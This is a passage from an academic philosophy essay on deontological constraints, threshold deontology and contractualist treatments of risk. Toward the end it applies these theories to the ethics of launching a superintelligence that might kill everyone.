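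Anscombe used "innocent" to mean "not harming", regardless of blame. A conscript may bear no responsibility for a war, but he is fighting in it, so the enemy may attack him even while he sleeps in camp. Once he surrenders, he is innocent and nobody may kill him. Workers who supply an army with weapons are doing harm in this sense, while a farmer whose wheat the troops may eat is not. Her claim also covers only killing "as a means". She did not count a careful raid on a munitions factory as murder, even though it is certain to kill some civilians. She did count it as murder when the attacker can reach his target only by making a whole population the object of his attack. Many philosophers dispute this distinction.

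Truman's defenders replied that the bombs ended the war and saved more lives than they took. Without them, the Allies would have invaded Japan. Soldiers on both sides would have died in great numbers, the Japanese might have massacred their prisoners, and ordinary bombing would have gone on killing civilians. Anscombe granted nearly all of this, "given the conditions". But she argued that the Allies had created those conditions by insisting on unconditional surrender, although they knew that Japan had twice asked Stalin to help negotiate an end to the war. She believed that the Japanese rejected the terms on offer chiefly out of loyalty to the emperor. On her account, the invasion was necessary only to force an unconditional surrender, which the Allies did not have to demand.

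A consequentialist can accept this reply, since it amounts to saying that Truman had a better option. The reply also depends on whether Japan would have agreed to any terms acceptable to the Allies, which historians still dispute. On Anscombe's principle, the bombing would have been murder even if the only alternative had been a bloodier invasion.

Anscombe's critics therefore asked whether she would boil a baby if nothing else could save a thousand people, or even a million, from a catastrophe. In her pamphlet, she mocks the question but does not answer it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, she held elsewhere that a truly moral person would not even consider such an act, a position the encyclopedia describes as absolutism stated with impatience. She had some reason to be impatient, because nobody in 1945 faced that choice. But a principle containing the word "always" has to hold even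 in extreme cases, and refusing to discuss those cases does not show that it does.

She has a better answer to another objection, that nobody can say exactly where legitimate attack ends and murder begins. She agreed that there are borderline cases but denied that they matter here, because some acts are well to one side of the line, wherever it is. For example, we can know that the children of Hiroshima were innocent without an exact definition of "innocent".

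Anscombe also blamed pacifism for the bombing of cities. She argued that people who believe all killing in war is evil, but that they have to fight anyway, stop asking whom they may kill. Opponents of absolutism can use similar reasoning against her. Someone who learns that the ban on killing holds even when breaking it would save a million lives may decide that nobody can live by such a rule, and then take it lightly when breaking it would save only five. But Anscombe conceded that bad effects of this kind would not count against pacifism if it were true, and by the same reasoning they would not count against absolutism if it were true.

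### The paradox of deontology

Absolutists and more moderate deontologists share a problem that arises even without a catastrophe. Burri illustrates it with a version of the trolley case in which a killer has tied five people to a track and sent a trolley toward them. You are standing on a bridge over the track next to a massive man, whose body would stop the trolley if you pushed him off. Most people say you may not push him. But if killing an innocent person is such a terrible violation of his rights, why not commit one such violation to prevent five?

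Philosophers call this the paradox of deontology. Scheffler (1985), in *Agent-Centred Restrictions, Rationality, and the Virtues*, found a "distinct air of paradox" around deontological views, even though much of common-sense morality agrees with them. He argued that nothing about the man on the bridge can explain the ban on pushing him, because the five people on the track have the same features, such as dignity or a life plan. Someone who wants a goal achieved also normally has reason to choose the option that achieves more of it. Scheffler accepted that people may give their own lives and projects extra weight, so they need not always do the most good, but he found no comparable reason to forbid them from doing so.

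One reply is that wrongs to different people do not add up, since no single person suffers all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that the same reasoning would apply to deaths. A trolley driver would then have no reason to steer away from five workmen and toward one, or even to avoid steering away from one and toward five.

Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams looked instead at the person who acts. If you push the man, *you* will have killed someone, whereas if you do nothing, somebody else will have. Nagel added that a person who aims at something evil, even as a means to a good end, is guided by evil. Frances Kamm, who has done much to develop the theory of inviolability, came to doubt this approach because of a case she describes in *Frances Kamm* (2009), an interview by Alex Voorhoeve. Suppose you have set a bomb that will kill five people, and you can stop it only by killing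 a sixth. All the killings would be yours, so if you were concerned with your own record, you should kill one person rather than five. Kamm thinks you still may not kill the sixth person, and Thomson reached the same conclusion about the surgeon who had poisoned his patients.

### Inviolability as a status

Kamm focused on the victims rather than the killer. If it were permissible to kill one person to save five others from being killed, she told Voorhoeve, "it would imply that all of us were useable in a certain way". The permission would apply to everybody, including the five it saved. If killing the one is wrong, then nobody may treat any of the six that way. This remains true of the five even as they are being murdered, because the killer ignores their status but cannot lower it.

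On her account, then, inviolability is a fact about what people may do to one another, so it does not increase when murders become rarer. Pushing the man would reduce the number of killings, but it would not make anyone more inviolable, and if pushing him were permissible, everyone would be less so. This removes the contradiction Scheffler suspected, because the deontologist no longer has a goal that she refuses to pursue efficiently.

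Nagel later adopted Kamm's account, according to a review of his *Concealment and Exposure and Other Essays* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. *The Value of Inviolability* (Nagel 2008) describes human rights as rights against being sacrificed or used "even in the service of valuable ends". Warren Quinn, whom Burri quotes, wrote that if morality let others kill or injure a person whenever that was best for everyone together, it would picture him "as a cell in the collective whole".

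Numbers still matter, though constraints restrict how people may save the larger number. Kamm thinks that if you can rescue either one person or five from having their rights violated, without mistreating anybody, you should rescue the five. She did not accept Voorhoeve's suggestion that rights might be like friendship, where someone who drops one demanding friend to make two new ones does not care more about friendship.

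Shelly Kagan objected that a person's status might also depend on how much others may do to save him. He called this saveability, and it falls as inviolability rises. A morality that forbids killing one person to save five makes people more inviolable but less saveable than a morality that permits it. Someone who did not know which of the six he would be would have a five-in-six chance of dying under the first morality and a one-in-six chance under the second. It is therefore unclear why the first should express more respect for him.

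Kamm replied that status belongs to people as individuals. To find out how much one person matters, she said, we should ask how large a loss others would have to bear to save that person. The number of people we would kill to save a thousand depends on the size of the group. She compared this to a homeowner who would give up a valuable jug to keep a large collection of knick-knacks, although no single knick-knack is worth much. Voorhoeve answered that we can learn something about the value of each knick-knack from the number it takes to outweigh the jug. He seems right, since a person whom others may kill to save two is surely less inviolable than one whom others may kill only to save a thousand.

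In a related criticism, Michael Otsuka argued that people are sovereign over their own lives partly because they may enforce their rights, and that permission to push the man would give the five another way to enforce theirs. Burri accepts that sovereignty includes enforcing one's rights, but only against attackers, so the five may use force against the killer who tied them to the track but not against the man on the bridge, who has done nothing to them.

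Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen thinks the theory leaves a gap, because inviolability is only one of the things that determine a person's moral status. Even if we may sometimes kill one person to prevent more killings, something else could make up for the lost inviolability. He argues that if Kamm insists this particular kind of inviolability gives people their worth, she assumes what she set out to prove and gives those who doubt the constraint no reason to agree. He also asks which human feature makes people inviolable. Kamm suspects it has to do with rationality, but newborn babies are not yet rational, and most people would still refuse to torture one newborn to stop five others from being tortured.

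Kamm admits that she cannot yet say what conception of the person underlies her judgments. She also rejects the suggestion that people could raise their status by adopting stricter rules, because in her view they either have that status or do not. Her theory therefore makes the refusal to push the man coherent, but it gives a reader who would push him little reason to change his mind.

### Supreme emergencies

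Even someone who accepts the theory has to say how far inviolability goes. Kant endorsed the Latin saying *fiat iustitia, pereat mundus*, "let justice be done, though the world perish", though in his milder reading only the world's rogues perish. No one in the eighteenth century could have faced the choice that the saying literally describes. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a modern version, in which a hidden nuclear device will kill a million people unless someone tortures an innocent person. Many philosophers think that any theory that forbids the torture must be false.

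The legal philosopher Michael Moore drew that conclusion and called himself a threshold deontologist. Alexander (2000), who argues against Moore's view in *Deontology at the Threshold*, summarizes it this way: nobody may kill or torture one innocent person to save two or three others, but once enough people are at risk, the same act becomes permissible and perhaps obligatory. Moore thought this applied most clearly when the act prevents something horrible, rather than making already comfortable people better off.

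Threshold deontologists disagree about what the threshold is. In the simplest version it is a fixed amount of harm, and beyond it only consequences count. In the sliding version it rises with the seriousness of the wrong, so that it takes more to justify killing ten people than to justify killing one. If one may kill only when the act saves more than *t* people for each person killed, then killing *k* people requires saving more than

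t × k

others. Nagel once suggested fifty deaths as an example of a threshold for killing an innocent person. With t = 50, the surgeon may not kill one patient for the sake of five, but a person may kill one to save a plane with 400 people on board. The sliding version gives the same verdicts as a form of consequentialism in which each death that a person causes counts as much as fifty that he fails to prevent. Critics conclude that it is consequentialism in disguise. The disguise would make a large practical difference, however, because an ordinary consequentialist would let the surgeon operate.

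The most famous historical application is in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), by the political theorist Michael Walzer. He argued that a political community may deliberately attack civilians only in a "supreme emergency", a phrase he took from Winston Churchill. The danger must be both imminent and extraordinary, so the threat of defeat in an ordinary war is not enough. Walzer thought Britain met both conditions after the fall of France in 1940, when Nazi Germany threatened everything decent in human life and bombers were the only weapon that could reach it. He thought the emergency was over by the middle of 1942, with the Soviet Union and the United States in the war. British bombers kept attacking cities for three more years, and most of their victims died in that period.

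Walzer did not think Hiroshima qualified either, because Japan did not pose a threat like that of the Nazis and the United States could have negotiated. An absolutist and a threshold deontologist thus agree, for much the same reason, about the case that is supposed to divide them. They disagree about Britain in 1940. Even there, Walzer thought that leaders who order such attacks override but do not cancel the rights of the people they kill, and so remain guilty of a wrong they had to commit.

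### One life short

*Deontology and the Arbitrary* examines a series of choices in which terrorists demand that you murder one innocent person. Doing so would save one hostage in Act 1, two in Act 2, and so on up to Act 400. A threshold deontologist thinks that Act 1 is wrong and Act 400 is right. If the threshold is at Act 27, she should be able to explain why it is not at Act 26 or Act 28. She cannot just answer that 27 deaths are worse than 26, because every other step in the series also adds a death.

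Moore compared the problem to the old puzzle about heaps. Nobody can say how many stones make a heap, but heaps exist, and a single stone is not one. *Deontology and the Arbitrary* rejects a similar comparison with colors. There is no exact point at which red becomes orange, but people agree roughly where it happens. Their agreement settles the matter for colors, but it cannot settle a moral question, because a whole society may be wrong. So placing the change somewhere between 50 and 60 is as arbitrary as placing it at exactly 57. We can say roughly when a driver with a dying passenger may break a speed limit, because the limit exists to reduce deaths and injuries. A deontologist has no such purpose to appeal to, because she holds that murder is wrong in itself.

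This shows that nobody has derived the number, and perhaps that nobody could, but not that both ends of the series are in doubt. Anscombe's reply about drawing lines can be used here too, though she would have strongly objected to this use of it. Someone who is sure that saving two people cannot justify a murder, and equally sure that saving a million can, would be rash to give up either belief just because they lack a formula.

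Alexander's other objection concerns cases near the threshold, wherever it is set. Suppose that a hidden bomb will go off in a building, that the only way to stop it is to kill one innocent person, and that this becomes permissible when at least 1,000 people would otherwise die.

| People in the building | May you kill the innocent person? | Deaths if you follow the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 998 | No | 998 |
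| 999 | No | 999 |
| 1,000 | Yes | 1 |
| 1,001 | Yes | 1 |

Suppose you may kill an innocent person to save people trapped in a building only if at least 1,000 people are inside. With 999 inside, you must let them all die. But if you drag in a passer-by, you may kill the innocent person and save everyone else, including the passer-by. Putting one more person in danger therefore reduces the death toll by 998. The reverse is just as strange, because if 1,000 people are inside and a rescuer carries one of them out, you must let the other 999 die.

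For consequentialists, the right choice also changes at a certain point, but that point comes when killing one person would save exactly one. Both options are then equally bad, so a mistake does almost no harm. At the threshold deontologist's line, one more person at risk changes the right choice, and with it the number of deaths by almost a thousand.

Defenders can refuse to count anyone whom the agent endangers in order to reach the threshold, just as courts may refuse a plea of necessity from someone who created the emergency. This excludes the passer-by whom you drag inside, but not a volunteer who walks in to bring the number up to 1,000 or a janitor who arrives for his shift.

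Another defense is that wrongness comes in degrees. If killing becomes gradually easier to justify as the number at risk rises, then killing one person to save 999 is only very slightly wrong, and only the label in the table changes suddenly. Nozick later said of his own view that he had not imagined the transition as smooth, but a smooth transition makes the theory more believable. The theory still requires letting 999 people die to avoid a very slight wrong, and a defender of gradual change may have to admit that a decent person would sometimes commit that wrong.

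In *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), Moore answers the complaint that thresholds are added only to save the theory from counterexamples. He argues that the more stringent obligation wins on both sides of the threshold, which is the point where the obligation to the people in danger becomes more stringent than the obligation not to kill. This explains why there is a threshold, but not how to measure the stringency of the two duties, so the number 1,000 remains as hard to defend as before.

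### Catastrophe on both sides of the scale

The position of the threshold may seem a technicality until someone applies it to a risk that everyone bears. Take the launch of a superintelligence that will either kill all eight billion people or save them all from dying of old age. Assume for now that the constraint on killing covers risks, that expected deaths count like actual ones, and that a life saved from aging counts as much as a life lost. If x is the probability of disaster, the launch kills an expected 8 billion × x people and saves an expected 8 billion × (1 − x). In the sliding version it is permissible only if

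(1 − x) > t × x, or x < 1 / (1 + t)

| View | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| No constraint, counting lives | 50% |
| Fixed threshold of 1,000 lives | 50% |
| Sliding threshold, 50 saved for each person killed | 2% |
| Sliding threshold, 1,000 saved for each person killed | 0.1% |
| Absolutism | None |

Even without a constraint, the limit is lower than Bostrom's 97%, because he counts years of life, and a successful launch would add many. The second row is more surprising, because a fixed threshold offers no protection here. Aging kills far more than 1,000 people, so under this theory the decision depends on consequences. A constraint that stops a surgeon from killing one patient would not stop a company from risking everyone's life. The size of the catastrophe becomes a reason for more caution only if the threshold rises with the number of potential victims. Absolutism makes any risk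 that the constraint covers unacceptable, but *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer 2010) argues that absolute prohibitions have problems of their own when harm is only probable.

Moore's emphasis on horrible consequences suggests another objection to the launch. If dying of old age is a misfortune but not a catastrophe, curing it may not be the kind of good that can override a right. But someone with a painful, fatal disease of old age could reasonably ask why his death should count for less than a death in an explosion.

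The size of the catastrophe also strengthens the case for violating rights to prevent it. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% implies over 800 million expected deaths, far above any threshold mentioned so far. Even Häggström's imaginary model, with its one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, has an expected toll of 8,000. If expected deaths count toward the threshold, a government that believed either figure might claim that it may imprison innocent researchers or bomb a data center with its night staff inside. The people who want to launch and the people who want to stop them could each claim an emergency and regard the other side's plan as the catastrophe.

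Threshold deontologists can limit such pleas by requiring that breaking a constraint be the only way to prevent the disaster and be likely to work. Walzer's requirement that the danger be imminent limits them further. A private attack on a laboratory would fail these tests because other laboratories would continue the work, governments can regulate it without killing anyone, and the attacker's estimate of the risk may be badly wrong. An absolutist can condemn the attack without any of this reasoning, which is a real advantage when frightened people are estimating the risk. But she must also condemn the killing in the rare case where it really is the last way to save everyone.

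The limits can also be overridden. Walzer accepted nuclear deterrence, in which governments threaten to kill millions of civilians to prevent an attack, because he saw no practical alternative. He described it as a supreme emergency that had become permanent, which implies that the civilians' rights are suspended indefinitely. Anscombe had asked who created the conditions that made the bomb seem necessary, and each nuclear state can answer that the others did.

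## Justifying a risk to each person who bears it

Contractualists hold that an act is wrong if principles that no one could reasonably reject forbid it, a theory T. M. Scanlon developed in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* traces the theory's appeal to the idea of living with others on terms of mutual respect. If a leader breaks a constraint in an emergency and kills someone, contractualists think the victim's family is entitled to a justification that compares what the victim lost with what some other person would have lost instead, rather than a count of the lives saved.

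A contractualist tests a principle by comparing each person's objection to it with other people's objections to the alternatives. If you would lose a finger under one rule, but somebody would lose an arm under every other rule, you cannot reasonably reject the first. People may object only on their own behalf, so the small objections of a thousand people do not add up to one large objection.

Scanlon's best-known example is a technician who lies trapped under live equipment during the broadcast of a World Cup match. He is in severe pain but will suffer no lasting injury. We can cut off the match for twenty minutes to rescue him now, or leave him there for an hour until it ends. Scanlon thinks we must rescue him, however many hundreds of millions are watching. No viewer loses anything close to what he suffers, and, as Nozick stressed, no larger being suffers all the viewers' disappointment.

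Refusing to add up different people's complaints can also give strange results. Derek Parfit imagined a case in which a woman and a million other people will all die at 30 unless we help. We can either let her live to 70 or let her and all the others live to 35. She could gain 40 years and each of the others only five, so her complaint is the strongest. Parfit thought it plainly false that we should favor her over a million people who would also die at 30.

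When the strongest complaints are equal, Scanlon lets numbers break the tie, so a lifeguard who can reach only one of two rocks should go to the one with five swimmers rather than the one with a single swimmer. He does not let the surgeon kill the young man to save the patients, even though each of them stands to lose as much as the young man does. He argues that we can reasonably refuse to let others take our lives, because the value of saving people does not justify killing someone. Parfit appealed instead to the anxiety and mistrust we would all feel if doctors were willing to kill us for our organs. The law professor Barbara Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, points out that any sensible utilitarian would give the same reason.

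### A vaccine that kills one person in a million

Fried also discusses a flu vaccine that kills one in every million people who receive it. Suppose the flu never kills, but an unvaccinated person has a one-in-ten chance of catching it and spending a week in bed. For someone with 40 years left to live, the vaccine's one-in-a-million chance of death takes away an expected 21 minutes of life, but the vaccine also spares them an expected 17 hours in bed. So before the injections start, hardly anyone has a reason to object.

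If a million people take the vaccine, the probability that at least one of them dies is 63%. If ten million take it, the probability is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000,000 ≈ 99.995%

and the expected number of deaths is ten. Each of the dead loses decades of life, while no survivor has gained more than a week out of bed. If we compare their complaints one at a time, as we did with the technician and the viewers, the dead have much the stronger objection. Public health officials could justify the program to everybody in advance and would be unable to justify it to ten of them afterward.

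Contractualists therefore have to decide whether to compare each person's prospects before the risk is taken (ex ante) or what each person ends up suffering (ex post).

In his 1998 book, Scanlon judged risks ex post and did not discount a burden by the probability that anyone would bear it. Applied consistently, this approach rules out far more than vaccines. Some careful driver will eventually kill a pedestrian who would have been better off if nobody had been allowed to drive. The same reasoning rules out skyscrapers and air travel. The philosopher John Broome called the result "moral gridlock", because somebody could veto almost anything.

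Scanlon saw the problem and replied that such a strict standard would be "too confining". He would allow risky projects as long as the people running them take reasonable precautions. Fried thinks this gives up the theory's main idea, because stricter precautions would mostly cause inconvenience spread over many people, and Scanlon lets that inconvenience count against a few deaths. The objection is hard to answer unless he can say how much precaution is reasonable without weighing the inconvenience against the deaths. Scanlon has since changed his position, crediting Johann Frick's work.

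### The case for looking at prospects

In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) defends the ex ante view. In one of his examples, a virus will kill a million children unless they get one of three vaccines.

| Vaccine | Result | Strongest complaint ex ante | Strongest complaint ex post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every child lives, with one leg paralyzed | A paralyzed leg | A paralyzed leg |
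| 2 | Each child has a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death | A 0.1% chance of death | Death |
| 3 | 999,000 children are healthy, and 1,000 children whose names we know die | Death | Death |

If we judge the vaccines ex post, Vaccine 1 is best and the other two are about equally bad. Frick thinks this overlooks an important difference between Vaccines 2 and 3. With Vaccine 2 we know that someone will die, but with Vaccine 3 "there is someone whom we know will die". We could not honestly tell that child's parents that choosing Vaccine 3 was in their child's interest.

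His main argument starts with a single child, Ann. If the value of her life is 10 in full health, 8 with a paralyzed leg, and 0 if she dies, then Vaccine 1 is worth 8 to her and Vaccine 2 is worth 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. A doctor who cared only about Ann would give her Vaccine 2. The same is true of every other child, so a doctor who cares about each of them should give it to them all. Whatever happens, the doctor can tell each family that Vaccine 2 was the best choice for their own child, which would not be true of Vaccine 1.

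Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, rejects this argument despite finding it seductive. The argument relies on the principle that we should choose an option if it gives everyone better prospects than any other. This principle causes problems when we know what will happen but not to whom.

### The case for looking at outcomes

Sophia Reibetanz described a field where a hundred laborers are working and one of them is sure to step on a buried mine. A passer-by can disarm it but will catch pneumonia if he does. The injury from the mine would be ten times as bad as the pneumonia. If we discount each laborer's complaint by the probability that he is the victim, it comes to 1/100 × 10, or a tenth of the passer-by's complaint, so the passer-by may walk away. Almost everyone thinks he should disarm the mine. Reibetanz concluded that if we know someone will suffer an injury, that person's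 complaint should count in full, even if we don't know who it will be.

In Rüger's example, a villain has locked 26 hostages in separate boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of heavy glass. You must choose whether he shoots at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the 25 heavy ones, which will stop the bullets but shatter, leaving the occupants slightly disfigured. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, a contractualist will tell you to save her, since slight disfigurement is a far smaller loss than death.

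Now suppose the boxes are opaque. If full health has a value of 10 and the disfigurement lowers it to 9.5, each hostage has these prospects:

- Shooting at the 25 heavy boxes: 1/26 × 10 + 25/26 × 9.5 = 9.52
- Shooting at the ordinary box: 25/26 × 10 + 1/26 × 0 = 9.62

Every hostage should prefer the second option, so on the ex ante view you should have one of them killed. Painting the glass has changed the answer, although the same person dies. The number of heavy boxes also affects the answer. With only ten, the prospects would favor saving the person in the ordinary box, although nobody's injury would be different. Rüger considers this the same adding-up that contractualists wanted to avoid.

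Frick could reply that the hostages themselves would choose the second option if asked. This reply is serious, and it shows how much the ex ante view draws on the idea of consent. But Frances Kamm doubts that agreement in advance is always enough. In her view, a town may let its ambulances speed if this saves five patients for every pedestrian killed, but it may not forbid an ambulance driver to brake for a pedestrian in the road, even if braking would lead to the deaths of five patients inside. The pedestrian had reason to accept the risk beforehand but has no reason to accept being run over now.

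Fried thinks such examples rely on what people happen to know at a particular moment. In real life, even someone who is being shot at is not certain to die, since the gun may jam. She suspects that a victim's visibility affects our feelings more than it affects what is right. If so, Kamm's two policies deserve the same verdict, and contractualists who judge known victims ex post and everyone else ex ante are drawing a distinction that depends on what people happen to know.

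Elizabeth Ashford reads Scanlon as committed to the ex post view, because his theory is about the actual effects of principles on particular people, but she is also one of that view's best-known critics. Defenders of the ex post view have tried to make it less restrictive. Rüger would discount a harm by the probability that *somebody* suffers it, so the harm to the mine victim still counts in full but an unlikely accident counts for less. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, proposes to count both the harms people suffer and the risks they live under. *The Luckless and the Doomed* makes the more modest claim that the ex post view remains "a live option" despite the problem of gridlock. None of these proposals justifies the flu vaccine by itself, because someone's death is virtually certain. Rüger allows that an ex post contractualist might appeal to overall wellbeing when refusing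 a risk would sacrifice too much, but he worries that a theory with this addition no longer explains very much.

### Whether the ex ante view collapses

Fried's charge against the ex ante view is that it reaches the same answers as cost-benefit analysis by a longer route. Suppose that each of *n* people gains a benefit *b* from some activity and faces a probability *q* of a loss *h*. Each of them has reason to accept it if

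b > q × h

A cost-benefit analyst adds up everyone's gains and losses and approves the activity if

n × b > n × q × h

The *n* cancels, so the conditions are identical. The economist John Harsanyi proved a more general result, summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If we treat people impartially, follow expected utility theory (the standard theory of rational choice under risk), and always prefer what gives everyone better prospects, we arrive at a form of utilitarianism. Frick accepts the last condition, so to avoid utilitarianism he must give up one of the others.

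In another of Frick's examples, a miner is trapped underground, and the money needed to rescue him could instead make the mine safer for 100 other workers, cutting each one's risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%. The safety work would save two lives in expectation, and the rescue only one. Frick would still rescue the miner, because he otherwise faces certain death, while each of the other workers can complain of at most two extra percentage points of risk. Here the ex ante view clearly differs from cost-benefit analysis.

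The difference disappears when enough lives are at stake. With 1,000 other workers, the safety work would save 20 expected lives, and Frick agrees that at some such number we should let the trapped miner die. He says this is because contractualism is not the whole of morality, and a much greater loss of life matters too. Rüger describes this as calling on utilitarianism for help. Frick doesn't say how many lives are enough to override contractualism, so his view has the same gap as threshold deontology.

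A better reply to Fried concerns people who bear a risk without sharing the benefit. Ashford's example is an Amish farmer who lives under a flight path and wants nothing that air travel provides. Even a tiny chance that a plane will fall on him makes his prospects worse, and the convenience of millions of passengers doesn't change that. A cost-benefit analyst would overrule his complaint. Fried agrees that the complaint offers a real alternative to adding up benefits and harms across people, and she mentions the more ordinary case of a poor town chosen as the site of a toxic waste dump. But she thinks contractualists will not stick to this alternative, because giving every such group a veto would bring back gridlock, and Scanlon himself was unwilling to prohibit air travel.

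### A fair system of risks

The farmer may have less to complain about if we consider airplanes together with the other risks people impose on each other. He benefits from living in a society that lets people, including him, pursue their own way of life, and that freedom always puts others at some risk. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has based a test on this idea. He holds that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

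Driving roughly passes this test, because you and I endanger each other on the road and both benefit from being able to drive to work. A factory does not pass just because its products benefit the country as a whole. Someone who lives downwind must also gain from the system, and must not bear a much larger share of its dangers than other people do. Hansson does not say exactly how to measure an advantage or which activities belong to the same system, and a generous enough answer could make almost any risk look fair. For example, a company could defend releasing a dangerous product by citing all the benefits that industry has ever brought its neighbors.

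In *The Distinctive Significance of Systemic Risk* (2017), Aaron James argues that systems of risk raise a moral problem of their own. Exposing people to risk systematically can be unjust, on his view, even when no harm follows and no single person is to blame. Jotwell, an online journal in which legal scholars recommend recent work, introduces the paper with a remark the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes made in the 1890s. Tort law, which deals with injuries, had grown up around isolated wrongs such as assaults and slanders, he observed, but the courts of his day mostly dealt with accidents from railroads and factories. If nobody in particular did wrong, the duty to make such a system safer has to fall on the people who jointly run it.

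A fair system would presumably also look after the people it injures. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* identifies this as a weakness of the ex ante view, because if the risk was justified to the victim beforehand, it is unclear what he can still claim after the accident. Fried (2012), in *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts*, warns against confusing whether an activity should be permitted with whether its victims should be compensated, since a society can permit an activity and still compensate everyone it harms. But compensation cannot make a fatal risk fair to someone who had no reason to take it.

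A gamble with everyone's life is hard to justify by Hansson's test. Eight billion people do not expose an AI company to anything like the danger it might expose them to, and the burdens cannot be expected to even out over later rounds when a single launch could kill everybody. The company would have to show that the gamble itself is good for each person, which it might be for some people.

### Ten years left or seventy

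Suppose launching a superintelligence will either kill everyone or add 20 years to every life. Consider a man who would otherwise live another 10 years and a girl who would live another 70. By Bostrom's life-expectancy rule, the launch improves the man's prospects if the risk that it kills everyone is below 67%, and the girl's if that risk is below 22%. At a risk of 30%, his expected remaining life rises from 10 years to 21, while hers falls from 70 years to 63. Either decision about the launch therefore gives one of them reason to object.

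Whose complaint should govern depends on how contractualists compare the two.

| Method of comparison | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| Anyone whose prospects get worse may refuse | 22% |
| The strongest complaint ex ante wins | 33% |
| The largest loss ex post wins, discounted by the probability that somebody suffers it | 22% |
| The largest loss ex post wins, with no discount | None |

In the second row, the man's interest outweighs the girl's at a risk of 30%, because he stands to gain 11 years and she stands to lose only seven. At 33%, their interests are equal, because he stands to gain 10 years and she stands to lose 10. In the third row, the girl's interest determines the highest acceptable risk, because she would lose the most if everyone died, while each of them would lose the same 20 years if the launch were canceled.

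Fried's charge fails in this case because the benefits are unequal. Someone maximizing total years of life would stop at a risk of 24% if nine people in ten were like the girl, and at 56% if nine in ten were like the man. A contractualist who follows the strongest ex ante complaint would stop at 33% in both cases. The contractualist limit can be the less cautious one, because in a mostly young population a few old people could insist on a launch that shortened nearly everyone else's expected life.

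Many people will still feel that the girl's complaint should decide the matter. One reason to agree is that people who are worse off may have stronger complaints, as Parfit suggested. The man is worse off if we count only the years ahead, but the girl is worse off if we count whole lives, since he has already had perhaps 75 years and she will have had about a dozen if the launch kills her. Whole lives seem the better measure, because the years he has enjoyed were as real a benefit as those she hopes for. Giving her complaint more weight for this reason would move the limit closer to 22%, though nobody has a formula for how much closer.

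Their interests also differ over whether to wait. Suppose that a ten-year delay would cut the risk from 20% to 5%. The man would die just before the launch and lose the 14 extra years he could have expected from launching now. The girl's expected life would rise from 72 years to 86, a gain of 14 years. Her complaint against launching now would be stronger than his against waiting if the delay cut the risk below 5%, and weaker if the risk stayed above 5%.

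All this assumes a modest benefit. If success gave everyone the 1,400 years that Bostrom imagines, the first three methods in the table would permit a risk of 95% or more, and the last would permit any risk short of certainty. Contractualism stops small benefits to many people from outweighing a large loss to one, but it doesn't stop an enormous benefit to each person from outweighing that person's probable death.

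A contractualist who wants to resist the gamble can appeal to a wider range of objections. Scharding (2021), in *Contractualism and risk preferences*, argues that people who dislike risk more than others do could reasonably reject a risk limit that suits the average person. Someone who would refuse Bostrom's coin flip for a doubled lifespan has an objection that expected years do not capture. Such objections must be bounded somehow, or the most timid person could veto any risk. Scanlon also allows complaints that have nothing to do with wellbeing, such as an objection to a rule that distributes burdens by race. A person might likewise object that strangers had risked her life without asking her, even if the odds were good.

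### When everyone dies together

Contractualists have particular difficulty treating a small risk of killing everybody at once as more serious than the same risk to each person separately. Judged ex ante, Häggström's AI model, which has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, is exactly as objectionable as the medicine that carries the same risk for each person separately. Judged ex post with Rüger's discount, the medicine is about a million times worse, because it is virtually certain to kill someone.

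The results look even stranger if we can remove only one danger. Suppose we can either save one person from certain death or eliminate the one-in-a-million risk to everyone. Each of the eight billion has a complaint only a millionth as strong as the dying person's, so on the ex ante view we should save the one, although the other choice would prevent 8,000 expected deaths. In *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, Francis (2024) objects to the popular versions of both views for this kind of reason. He argues that we should sometimes prevent a small risk of serious harm to a very large number of people, even if a few people will then certainly suffer the same harm.

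*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* suggests discounting complaints according to the objective risk of harm rather than the risk estimated from our evidence. If some feature of an AI system's design already makes it certain to kill us, on this view our complaint against launching it is a complaint against certain death, even if every expert believes the risk is one in a million. This fits the idea that ignorance should not weaken the victims' case. But the people deciding whether to launch can base their decision only on their estimates of the risk.

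Future generations raise a different problem. If humanity dies out, they will never exist and so cannot reject anything. In *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017), Elizabeth Finneron-Burns therefore argues that, for a contractualist, extinction is wrong because of what it does to the people alive at the time, who may die early or suffer from knowing that they are the last. On her view, the absence of later generations wrongs nobody. Her *What We Owe to Future People* (2024) develops a contractualist account of duties to later generations.

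In *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* (2022), Emma Curran made a related argument about people who will exist. She argued that efforts to prevent distant catastrophes usually give each future person only a very weak claim to our help, because each is so unlikely to benefit. Longtermists get their enormous totals by adding those claims together, which contractualists refuse to do. The 10¹⁶ future lives that dominated the consequentialist calculation therefore count for very little under contractualism, and the main argument for making the man with 10 years left wait loses almost all its force.

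Scanlon meant his theory to cover only what people owe to one another, so a contractualist can still think extinction terrible for other reasons. Frick, for example, has argued that humanity is valuable in itself and that we have reason to preserve it. But nobody can raise the loss of that value as a complaint on their own behalf, and contractualists have no agreed way to weigh it against the complaint of a man who will die if the launch is delayed.

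## Consequentialist reasons to keep firm rules

A consequentialist can also refuse to cut up the young man, without appealing to his status or his complaint. She may believe that only results ultimately matter, but that people who treat rights as nearly inviolable get better results than people who weigh up every case. If she is right, the surgeon should not calculate whether cutting him up would do more good.

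### Judging rules instead of acts

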